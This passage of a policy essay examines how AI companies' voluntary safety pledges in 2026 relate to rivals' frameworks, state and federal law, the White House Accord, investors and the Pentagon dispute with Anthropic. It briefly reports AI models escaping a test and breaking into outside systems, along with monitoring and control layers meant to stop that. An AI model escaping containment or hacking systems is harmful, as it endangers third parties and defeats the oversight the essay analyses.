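Meta is the better test. In its earlier framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. METR still quoted this promise in December 2025, but by June a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that Meta had backslid on pausing. So the change probably came with Meta's framework of 7 April, six weeks after RSP 3.0.

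That timing fits the worry, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the change. Meta's new framework is at least 40 pages long, and a large company would struggle to write and approve one in six weeks, but Meta could easily have changed a few sentences about pausing in that time. Dated drafts would show whether the old promise was still in the text on 23 February.

Google DeepMind had a weaker commitment to abandon. METR counted its previous framework among those with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues scored that part at 25% or less. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the company had since effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions, but didn't say which version voided them. So Google DeepMind may have begun weakening its commitments before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

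The second half of the worry looks wrong so far. Meta now promises a report with each major release that covers test results, safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and more of its internal use of models. The new laws may partly explain these changes, since they require companies to disclose similar information.

### How one retreat could spread

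An invented example shows why a company might drop a safeguard after a rival does, even if it would have preferred to keep it. In the example, two companies filter dangerous questions. The filter costs each company $c$ because it uses computing power and annoys some customers. A company that keeps it earns $r$ from people who value visible safety. If only one company drops the filter, it takes business worth $s$ from the other but loses $p$ from damage to its reputation. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other or suffers the reputational loss.

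With $c=2$, $s=3$, $r=1$ and $p=6$, each company faces these payoffs:

| The company's choice | Rival keeps the filter | Rival drops the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | $r-c=-1$ | $r-c-s=-4$ |
| Drop it | $s-p=-3$ | $0$ |

If the rival keeps the filter, the company should keep it too, because losing 1 is better than losing 3. If the rival drops it, the company should drop it, because zero is better than losing 4. Whether both companies keep the filter or both drop it, neither gains by switching alone, so both situations are stable.

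The general conditions are:

- If $r>c+s$, keeping the filter is best whatever the rival does.
- If $r<c+s<r+p$, both keeping and both dropping are stable. The numbers above are of this kind, since $c+s=5$ lies between 1 and 7.
- If $c+s>r+p$, dropping the filter is best whatever the rival does.

A company usually has to decide without knowing what its rival will do. If $q$ is the chance that the rival keeps the filter, the company should keep its own only if

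$$q\geq\frac{c+s-r}{p}=\frac{4}{6}\approx 67\%.$$

When a leading company announces a retreat, its competitors may revise this estimate. If they lower it from an 80% chance to 50%, they will drop their filters even though their own costs and customers haven't changed.

They may also learn that the penalty is smaller than they thought. Suppose the first company to retreat gets a week of bad publicity and loses hardly any customers, so that $p$ turns out to be 3. A company that drops the filter alone then loses nothing overall, whereas it would lose 1 by keeping it. Each company would now drop the filter even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

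Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the pause commitment for a reason that amounts to fear of the outcome in the top right of the table. That may be a good reason for Anthropic to avoid a burdensome promise, but its rivals can read the same document and conclude that Anthropic won't hold back either.

So far the companies have weakened promises about future models more than safeguards already in use. Anthropic kept its filters, and both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down later in 2026 despite their weaker pledges. If the illustration applies to the industry, outsiders should watch whether a company removes a working safeguard and how quickly others follow.

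It also suggests a problem with promises to pause only if everyone else does. Google DeepMind's chief executive has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in saying he would support a pause, but no company has promised to go first. With the numbers above, each company does better when both drop the filter than when both keep it, so neither has a commercial reason to negotiate restoring it. If $r$ were 3, neither would gain by restoring the filter alone after both had dropped it, but each would earn 1 if they restored it together, so conditional promises would be more likely to lead to an agreement.

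The payoffs in the table include only the companies' gains and losses, not the harm to people from a weapon that the filter would have blocked. The outcome that suits both companies can therefore be much worse for everyone else.

### Whether a careful competitor speeds up the race

In the illustration, the same two companies always compete, but critics of Anthropic object that it added a strong competitor. Amodei argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to adopt safer practices. A new competitor also gives every other company more business to lose by waiting, which means a larger $s$ in the illustration. If $s$ rose from 3 to 6, both companies would drop the filter even with the original penalty, because $c+s$ would be 8 and $r+p$ only 7.

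Anthropic can also speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible. In the first half of 2026, its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some runs cost less than $50. Competitors then knew that a model could do this, and their managers had a reason to spend more on catching up.

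Anthropic's defenders reply that someone else would soon have built such a system anyway, and there is some support for this. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, within days of its public release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. If officials were worried about both models, OpenAI was probably not years behind Anthropic.

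The gap between two companies' releases doesn't measure how much the first company sped things up, because that depends on when the second would have finished without the first. Suppose Anthropic releases a model in April and a rival matches it in July. If the rival would have finished in July anyway, Anthropic brought the ability forward by three months. If the rival hurried because of Anthropic and would otherwise have finished in October, Anthropic brought it forward by six months. But if Anthropic had never existed, the rival might have had Anthropic's researchers and customers and finished in May, in which case Anthropic brought it forward by only one month.

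People also disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, making it stronger and leaving it with one fewer close competitor. They might have left the field, or investors might have funded another company with less interest in safety. Someone who compares Anthropic with that other company will judge it more favorably than someone who imagines its founders working on safety at a university.

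Rivals' internal records could narrow the disagreement. It would support the critics if a rival's managers wrote that they were bringing a launch forward because of an Anthropic model, and it would support Amodei if they wrote that they were delaying a launch until their filters were as good as Anthropic's. Both kinds of message may exist, and a few examples of each would show that both effects are real, but not which is larger.

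### A promise to match better safeguards

RSP 3.0 contains a promise that could provide more direct evidence of a race to the top. Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a comparable cost. The old clause, by contrast, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. The policy still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

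Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong and the cost comparable, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise. Security is especially hard to judge because the details that would prove whose protections work better are the ones companies most want to keep secret. Amazon scored higher than Anthropic for describing its security measures, with 74% against 40%, but a better description doesn't prove that Amazon's protections work better.

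OpenAI's new monitoring of its models' internal activity is a better candidate, because OpenAI has published an estimate of its cost. If outside testers find that it catches dangerous behaviour that Anthropic's monitoring misses, Anthropic should adopt something as good or explain why it can't.

An observer could test the promise using Anthropic's Risk Reports, which have to compare its safeguards with those of competitors. The promise would pass if, within two reports of a finding that a competitor had a stronger safeguard, Anthropic had closed the gap and an outside tester had confirmed it. It would fail if Anthropic accepted the finding and had the money for the safeguard but did nothing. If no outsider can compare the companies' safeguards, the promise remains untested.

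The same reports could also show whether rivals are leading Anthropic to lower its standards. The company may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Several such approvals and no matched safeguards would suggest that competition was lowering Anthropic's standards more than raising them.

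The promise might discourage rivals from making some improvements. A shop that promises to match any lower price can keep prices high, because its competitors know that a price cut won't win them customers for long. Likewise, a company that wants to stand out for safety has less reason to build a better filter if Anthropic will soon have one too. But a company that mainly fears losing business to Anthropic has more reason to build one, since Anthropic would have to bear the same cost.

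## Do pledges lead to law or take its place?

A safety pledge may convince lawmakers that a safeguard is feasible and that every company should be required to adopt it. American carmakers sold seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, and federal rules made them compulsory in new cars from 1968. But a pledge may also convince lawmakers that the industry has dealt with the problem and that no law is needed. After Senate hearings on violent video games in 1993, the industry set up its own age ratings, and Congress never passed the ratings bill that senators had threatened.

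Whether a pledge leads to law or takes its place can matter more than whether the company keeps it. A law also binds companies that never promised anything, so a mediocre pledge that leads to a good law could do more for safety than an excellent pledge that prevents one.

### Why companies regulate themselves first

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how an industry can prevent a law. Supporters of a law have to spend time and money organising, lobbying and winning votes. Companies can therefore do just enough voluntarily that what a law would add is no longer worth campaigning for.

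A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a law requiring strict safeguards would be worth $B=100$ to the public, and a successful campaign for it would cost $F=30$. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If they voluntarily adopt safeguards worth $V$, the law would add only $B-V$, so a campaign is worthwhile only if

$$B-V>F.$$

The companies can prevent the law by adopting safeguards worth 70. The public still gets those safeguards, and the companies avoid the last and probably most expensive part of what the law would have required. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which this outcome leaves everyone at least as well off.

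For AI, this depends on the doubtful assumption that the public knows what it is getting. If people think a pledge is worth 70 when it is worth 20, they still won't campaign, and they end up with only 20. Outsiders know so little about AI companies' security and internal testing that they could easily make an error this large.

In the model, companies also promise more when a law becomes easier to win. If a scandal cut the cost of the campaign from 30 to 10, they would have to offer 90. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in state-level data on toxic emissions in the US. Companies cut emissions more in states where conservation groups had more members, presumably because regulation was a bigger threat there. This is evidence that the threat of a law leads companies to act voluntarily, but not that their action then stops the law.

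In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested whether companies' voluntary programmes reduce demand for strict government rules. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, even fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for stricter rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

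The experiments isolate the effect of the programme much better than any comparison of real laws could. However, an official voting in a legislature has to consider party leaders, donors and possible scandals, which a survey respondent does not. The result makes it plausible that AI pledges weaken support for AI laws, but we still need to check whether this has happened in practice.

### What the laws took from the frameworks

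Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary standards like its RSP helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Gallagher accepts the connection but says lawmakers had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, so they gave the frameworks legal weight and let the companies decide what the frameworks contained.

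Both states had considered stronger laws. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and appointed a working group to study the issue instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). SB 53 followed a year later. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law.

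The EU's Code took more from the frameworks than either state did.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company must publish one and follow it | Much the same | The company must send one to the EU's AI Office |
| Capability thresholds | The company describes its own | Much the same | The company defines its own levels of risk |
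| Safeguards | The company describes its approach | Much the same | The company must reduce risk to a level it has defined as acceptable |
| Halting | Not required | Not required | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
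| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Signing the Code is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to comply with the Act.

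California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Anthropic's old "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The nearest provision only requires a company to describe its approach to applying safeguards based on its test results.

One company might write in its SB 53 framework that it will not release a dangerous model until its filters stop 99 of every 100 attacks, while another writes that it will consider proportionate safeguards. If both then release models whose filters stop 90 of every 100 attacks, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though their models are equally risky. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to rewrite its framework.

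The Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 fits this incentive. Gallagher points out that it defines risk levels but ties no binding safeguards to them. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could probably have dropped its commitment to pause even if the RSP had been its official framework under the law.

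SB 53 still requires something new of large developers, which must now have a framework, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. These duties matter most for companies like xAI, which missed a voluntary deadline for publishing its full framework by six months.

Lawmakers may also have had a good reason to leave the details open. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for prescribing so little, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that officials shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government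 would set the results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the tests.

The frameworks probably shaped these laws, since all three require a kind of document that hardly existed before 2023. It is harder to say whether they made the laws stronger or weaker. If California would otherwise have passed nothing, the companies' example helped produce a modest law. If it would have passed a revised SB 1047, the frameworks gave Newsom a milder alternative, and the companies' pledges led to some legal requirements but took the place of others. Records of what the working group and the governor's staff considered after the veto would help show which is more likely.

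### Enforcing a company's own words

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer for breaking the framework it published under SB 53. As of early December, no fine under the law appears to have been made public. A complaint by critics about GPT-5.3-Codex in February looked like a possible first case, but the dispute over what OpenAI's framework meant would have made it a difficult one.

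When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on consumer protection and nuisance laws older than SB 53. But his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 was meant to cover. The consumer protection law he used also forbids business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still become relevant to the case.

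The older laws may be more useful than SB 53. Even SB 53's maximum fine is trivial for OpenAI, which Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion, so the court orders available under the older laws are a bigger threat. Under those laws, Bonta also doesn't have to prove that a published framework covered the test from which the models escaped.

OpenAI's voluntary statements are central to the claim that it misled people. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. A company that had said nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. If Bonta wins, courts will have made some safety promises enforceable without a new AI law, although other companies may respond by promising less.

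The case also shows how hard enforcement can be. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press it had engaged constructively with the office. If the state is right, even an official with subpoena power couldn't get a full list of incidents, and would have similar trouble checking whether a company had followed its framework.

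California also has a financial reason to treat AI companies leniently. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but lawmakers will also know these figures when they consider a costly new requirement.

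### What the companies asked lawmakers for

In an interview with TechCrunch in early 2026, Max Tegmark argued that AI companies could have had a binding law if they had wanted one. He said they should have jointly asked the government to turn their voluntary promises into rules for their most careless competitors. Instead, he said, they lobbied against regulation and asked people to trust them. He thought this was especially true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and to some extent of Anthropic.

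There is evidence that pledges take the place of law. Stein-Perlman recorded three companies' positions on SB 1047, and none supported the bill as first written. In August 2025, OpenAI explicitly asked Governor Newsom to let voluntary agreements take the place of state requirements, by treating companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to show the government their new models before release. His officials had cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, a change Politico called the AI industry's "latest victory" (quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

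AI companies have also supported laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace their rules. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026 for a federal law that would build on recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, OpenAI recommended mandatory review of models and wanted Congress to build on state laws including a relatively strong one from Illinois, which Anthropic also supported.

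AI companies and their executives have also funded both sides of the political fight over AI safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against congressional candidate Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

A company that asks for federal regulation may mainly want relief from state regulation. Someone familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were growing impatient because states were acting before there was a federal law that might override state rules. To judge a company's support for a bill, we therefore need to know which existing rules the bill would remove.

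Events in September 2026 partly tested Tegmark's claim that a joint request would have worked. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for more government oversight, but Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Their requests were clearly not enough by 2026, but the three men had not agreed on a bill, and the companies might have succeeded in 2023, when President Biden was asking Congress to act.

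A company's willingness to act voluntarily can weaken the case for a law, even when its chief executive is asking for one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, used the companies' own statements to argue against a law. He told them to "go ahead" and regulate themselves, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

### The White House Accord

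Two weeks later, self-regulation became the government's policy. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems, which is the kind of scandal that ought to make a law easier to win. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed on four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
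2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and ensures that any faults get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the faults.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not require a company to delay a release while it fixes a fault. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times, although both companies have published their own frameworks.

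The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December to discuss putting the Accord into practice. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from entering systems unexpectedly |
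| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This is progress, because the Accord had no such dates in September and an outsider can easily check whether a company has named an auditor. But nine weeks after signing, the companies were still agreeing on when to hire one. They will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what to check. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. That may not be a result of the Accord, since Anthropic had committed to it separately.

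### How politicians used the Accord

On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "robust internal controls" but did not commit to any legislation. In the Senate, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release. It would also have required companies to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

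This is weaker evidence than it seems that a pledge took the place of a law within a few hours. Johnson had argued earlier in September that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China and that AI companies bore responsibility. The Accord gave him another argument for a position he already held. Cruz objected to the bill before the White House published the Accord's text, and the reasons Roll Call reports don't include the Accord. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that America was in a race with China.

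The Accord could have prevented a law only by changing the mind of someone who might otherwise have supported one. If a senator had backed mandatory testing in August, then cited the Accord in October as a reason to wait, that would be good evidence of such a change. Johnson and Cruz are poor evidence because they would probably have done the same without the Accord.

Other senators used self-regulation to argue for legislation. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether people should trust companies heading for the largest share sales in history to put safety ahead of their shareholders. Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted to know which "self-imposed regs" the industry thought it could work within, perhaps as a step toward some kind of certification. Tillis was describing how a pledge can become the minimum a law requires, although a law that requires only what companies already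 accept may not change much.

The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations. A later bill that requires the four layers could make the Accord a floor by also letting officials stop a dangerous release, or a ceiling by forbidding states to ask for more.

A federal task force's report should soon provide some evidence. Trump set up the task force in October to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Counting from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadlines. The task force will be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will know little about whether the audits have made any model safer. If it recommends against legislation on the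 grounds that the Accord is working, it will be relying on evidence that the companies have completed their paperwork.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own federal bill to a few congressional offices. The press obtained a version in mid-October, and Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended it publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his defence at length and attacks most of it. They disagreed about three provisions in particular.

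- **State laws.** The draft would have overridden some state AI laws, a practice known as preemption. Cimino said Anthropic wanted this to be narrow and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and kept their courts' rules on liability. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard.
- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino argued that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to block the model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He added that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's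 only source of information inside it.
- **How much harm counts.** The draft took its threshold for catastrophic harm from California law. SB 53 sets this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Mowshowitz thought the threshold had always been a political compromise, and that after the attack on Hugging Face its supporters could have asked for a lower one.

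The draft went beyond the state laws in one important respect, by including a procedure for blocking a model, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has. But its threshold shows how a compromise can outlast the circumstances that made it necessary. Opponents of regulation had a strong bargaining position in California in 2025, and a year later a company that says it wants strong rules copied the resulting threshold into the federal draft.

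Federal preemption could also turn a helpful pledge into a harmful one. Suppose a company's framework leads three states to require outside audits, and Congress then passes a law that requires only a published framework and overrides the states' audit requirements. The pledge would first have led to state laws and then, as the model for a weaker federal law, helped to replace them. Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a company can shut down a model. The revised text should show whether Anthropic's original wording was careless or deliberate.

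### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed an outline for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and pacing the development of the most capable models. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor for state law and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Amodei also wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

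This sounds more generous to the states than the draft, and the criticism in October may have influenced it. But "most areas" could still allow the exceptions that Cimino defended, such as a single federal standard for disclosing tests. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both state law and liability. Liability matters because a law can weaken older protections just as a pledge can. If following a federal checklist were a complete defence, a company that accidentally hacked into a hospital could avoid all liability to it by showing that it had filed the right reports.

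Amodei presented Anthropic's recent voluntary actions, including delays to training, as first steps towards following these principles before any law requires them. The company is trying to repeat what it believes the RSP achieved, by showing that a practice is feasible and then asking lawmakers to require it of everyone. The first time, it took two years to go from Anthropic's policy to SB 53, and the law left out the commitment to pause. If the same thing happens again, a future law will require companies to publish a policy on how fast they develop AI but won't limit that speed.

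## Do investors, customers and staff reward safety?

When no law requires a safeguard, a company that adopts it does so at its own expense. A filter that costs $100 million a year is easy to keep if it brings in $120 million in extra profit from hospitals and banks that want a careful supplier. If it brings in nothing, managers have reason to drop it whenever money is short. Investors could reward a safety pledge by paying more for the company's shares, customers by choosing its models, and staff by turning down better-paid jobs elsewhere. Any of them can also punish a company for its pledges, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026.

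### What a share price can show

When a listed company announces a pledge or a pause, its share price can move within minutes. An *event study* estimates how much of the day's move came from the announcement. The researcher uses past returns to work out how strongly the share usually moves with the market, then subtracts the return that the market's own move would predict:

$$\text{abnormal return}=R-\beta R_m$$

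Here $R$ is the share's return on the day, $R_m$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. (The full version also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is normally tiny.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company announces a pause and its share price falls 2.0% on a day when the market falls 0.5%. If the share typically moves 1.2 times as much as the market, the expected fall is 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −1.4%. If the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns is 1.5%, a gap at least this large, in either direction, occurs on about a third of ordinary days, so the fall doesn't show what investors thought of the pause.

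It also doesn't show that investors were indifferent. With this much noise, researchers would usually want an abnormal return of about 3% before ruling out chance, which is roughly $45 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A pause could therefore cost shareholders $20 billion and be undetectable from one day's price. Averaging over five similar announcements would make an effect of 1.4% just about detectable, but few AI companies have made that many.

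Anthropic's shares show how hard this is. They rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November 2026, when the delay to its next model became news, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. In his essay, Amodei also asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, and investors may have liked the idea of slowing Anthropic's rivals.

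The shares were also only on their seventh day of trading, so nobody could estimate how much they move with the market. *Multi-Label Topic Model for Financial Textual Data* (2023), which measures share-price reactions to company announcements, normally uses a year of past returns and requires at least 73 days. Anthropic won't have 73 days of returns until about March 2027.

The news was also partly old. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had disclosed on 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay training a new base model by more than a month. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before it had any public shareholders, although it could still have timed the publicity to appeal to them.

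Even a large abnormal return can be ambiguous. A fall in the share price after a pause could mean that investors dislike spending on safety, or that they took the pause as a sign that the model had a serious fault.

No event study of AI governance news appears to have been published. The closest work, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), builds daily measures of news about several kinds of AI risk, estimates how strongly each company's shares moved with them, and tests whether the more exposed shares earned different returns. Coverage peaked around new laws, executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. But the study measures exposure to AI-risk news in general, so it can't show whether a pledge helped or hurt the company that made it.

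Researchers have looked more directly at news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that move closely with AI outperformed others by a wider margin around major model releases than at other times. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined Anthropic's product news in early 2026 and found that share prices fell most at companies whose revenues were most directly threatened. One of the dates it studied, 24 February, is also the day Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so anyone measuring how investors reacted to the policy change would have to separate that reaction from the effect of the product news.

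### What Anthropic told investors

A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal claims, so the document is a useful check on what the company says elsewhere. Anthropic reminded investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it can't consider only their financial interests. The filing devotes 93 pages to risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

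One of those risks comes from safety measures. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Anthropic's warning that its measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The article also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that depends so heavily on new models can lose a lot of money by delaying one for three months.

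Anthropic presented a lack of safety as a commercial risk too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are one of the few groups that could reward safety directly, by charging careful companies less, but they can't do this properly for a disaster too big to insure.

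Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation. This weakens the reward for being careful. Suppose an incident at any one of five companies would cost each of them $10 billion. A safeguard that cuts one company's chance of an incident by two percentage points saves that company an expected $200 million and the five together an expected $1 billion. The company's shareholders would want it to spend no more than $200 million on the safeguard, even though the industry would gain from it at any price below $1 billion.

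Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they include nearly everything that could go wrong. We therefore can't tell from a warning that safety measures may reduce revenue whether they have. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus understated both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. The training delay Anthropic had just disclosed is some evidence that it would slow down alone, although a delay of about a month is a modest sacrifice.

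Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite plenty of warning about its safety commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The commitments therefore didn't make the shares unsellable, but investors may have bought the shares for the company's revenue and merely tolerated the commitments. The valuation had been about $2 trillion in mid-August, and Yeni Şafak attributes the decline to slower growth, falling prices and competition.

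Professional investors give some weight to governance. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Its main concerns were who would control the company and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. A governance reform that investors can't understand may therefore lower the share price even if they like its purpose.

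OpenAI does not seem to have published a prospectus yet. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares. Its prospectus will be worth comparing with Anthropic's, particularly on whether OpenAI treats its safety committee's power to stop a release as a risk to revenue.

### The Pentagon dispute

The US government is the one customer known to have punished an AI company for its safety limits. Anthropic was negotiating a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and would not let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that when the talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's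 products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically kept that label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

The courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth act against Anthropic |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the measures |
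| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation by two votes to one |
| By 26 October | Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but called the wider measures "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she was sceptical partly because Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make Anthropic supply its technology, days before he called the company a security risk.

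The appeals court considered a different rule and did not dispute Lin's conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that its motives didn't matter. The judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the military considered necessary. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can count a model's safeguards against its maker when choosing suppliers, even safeguards adopted in good faith.

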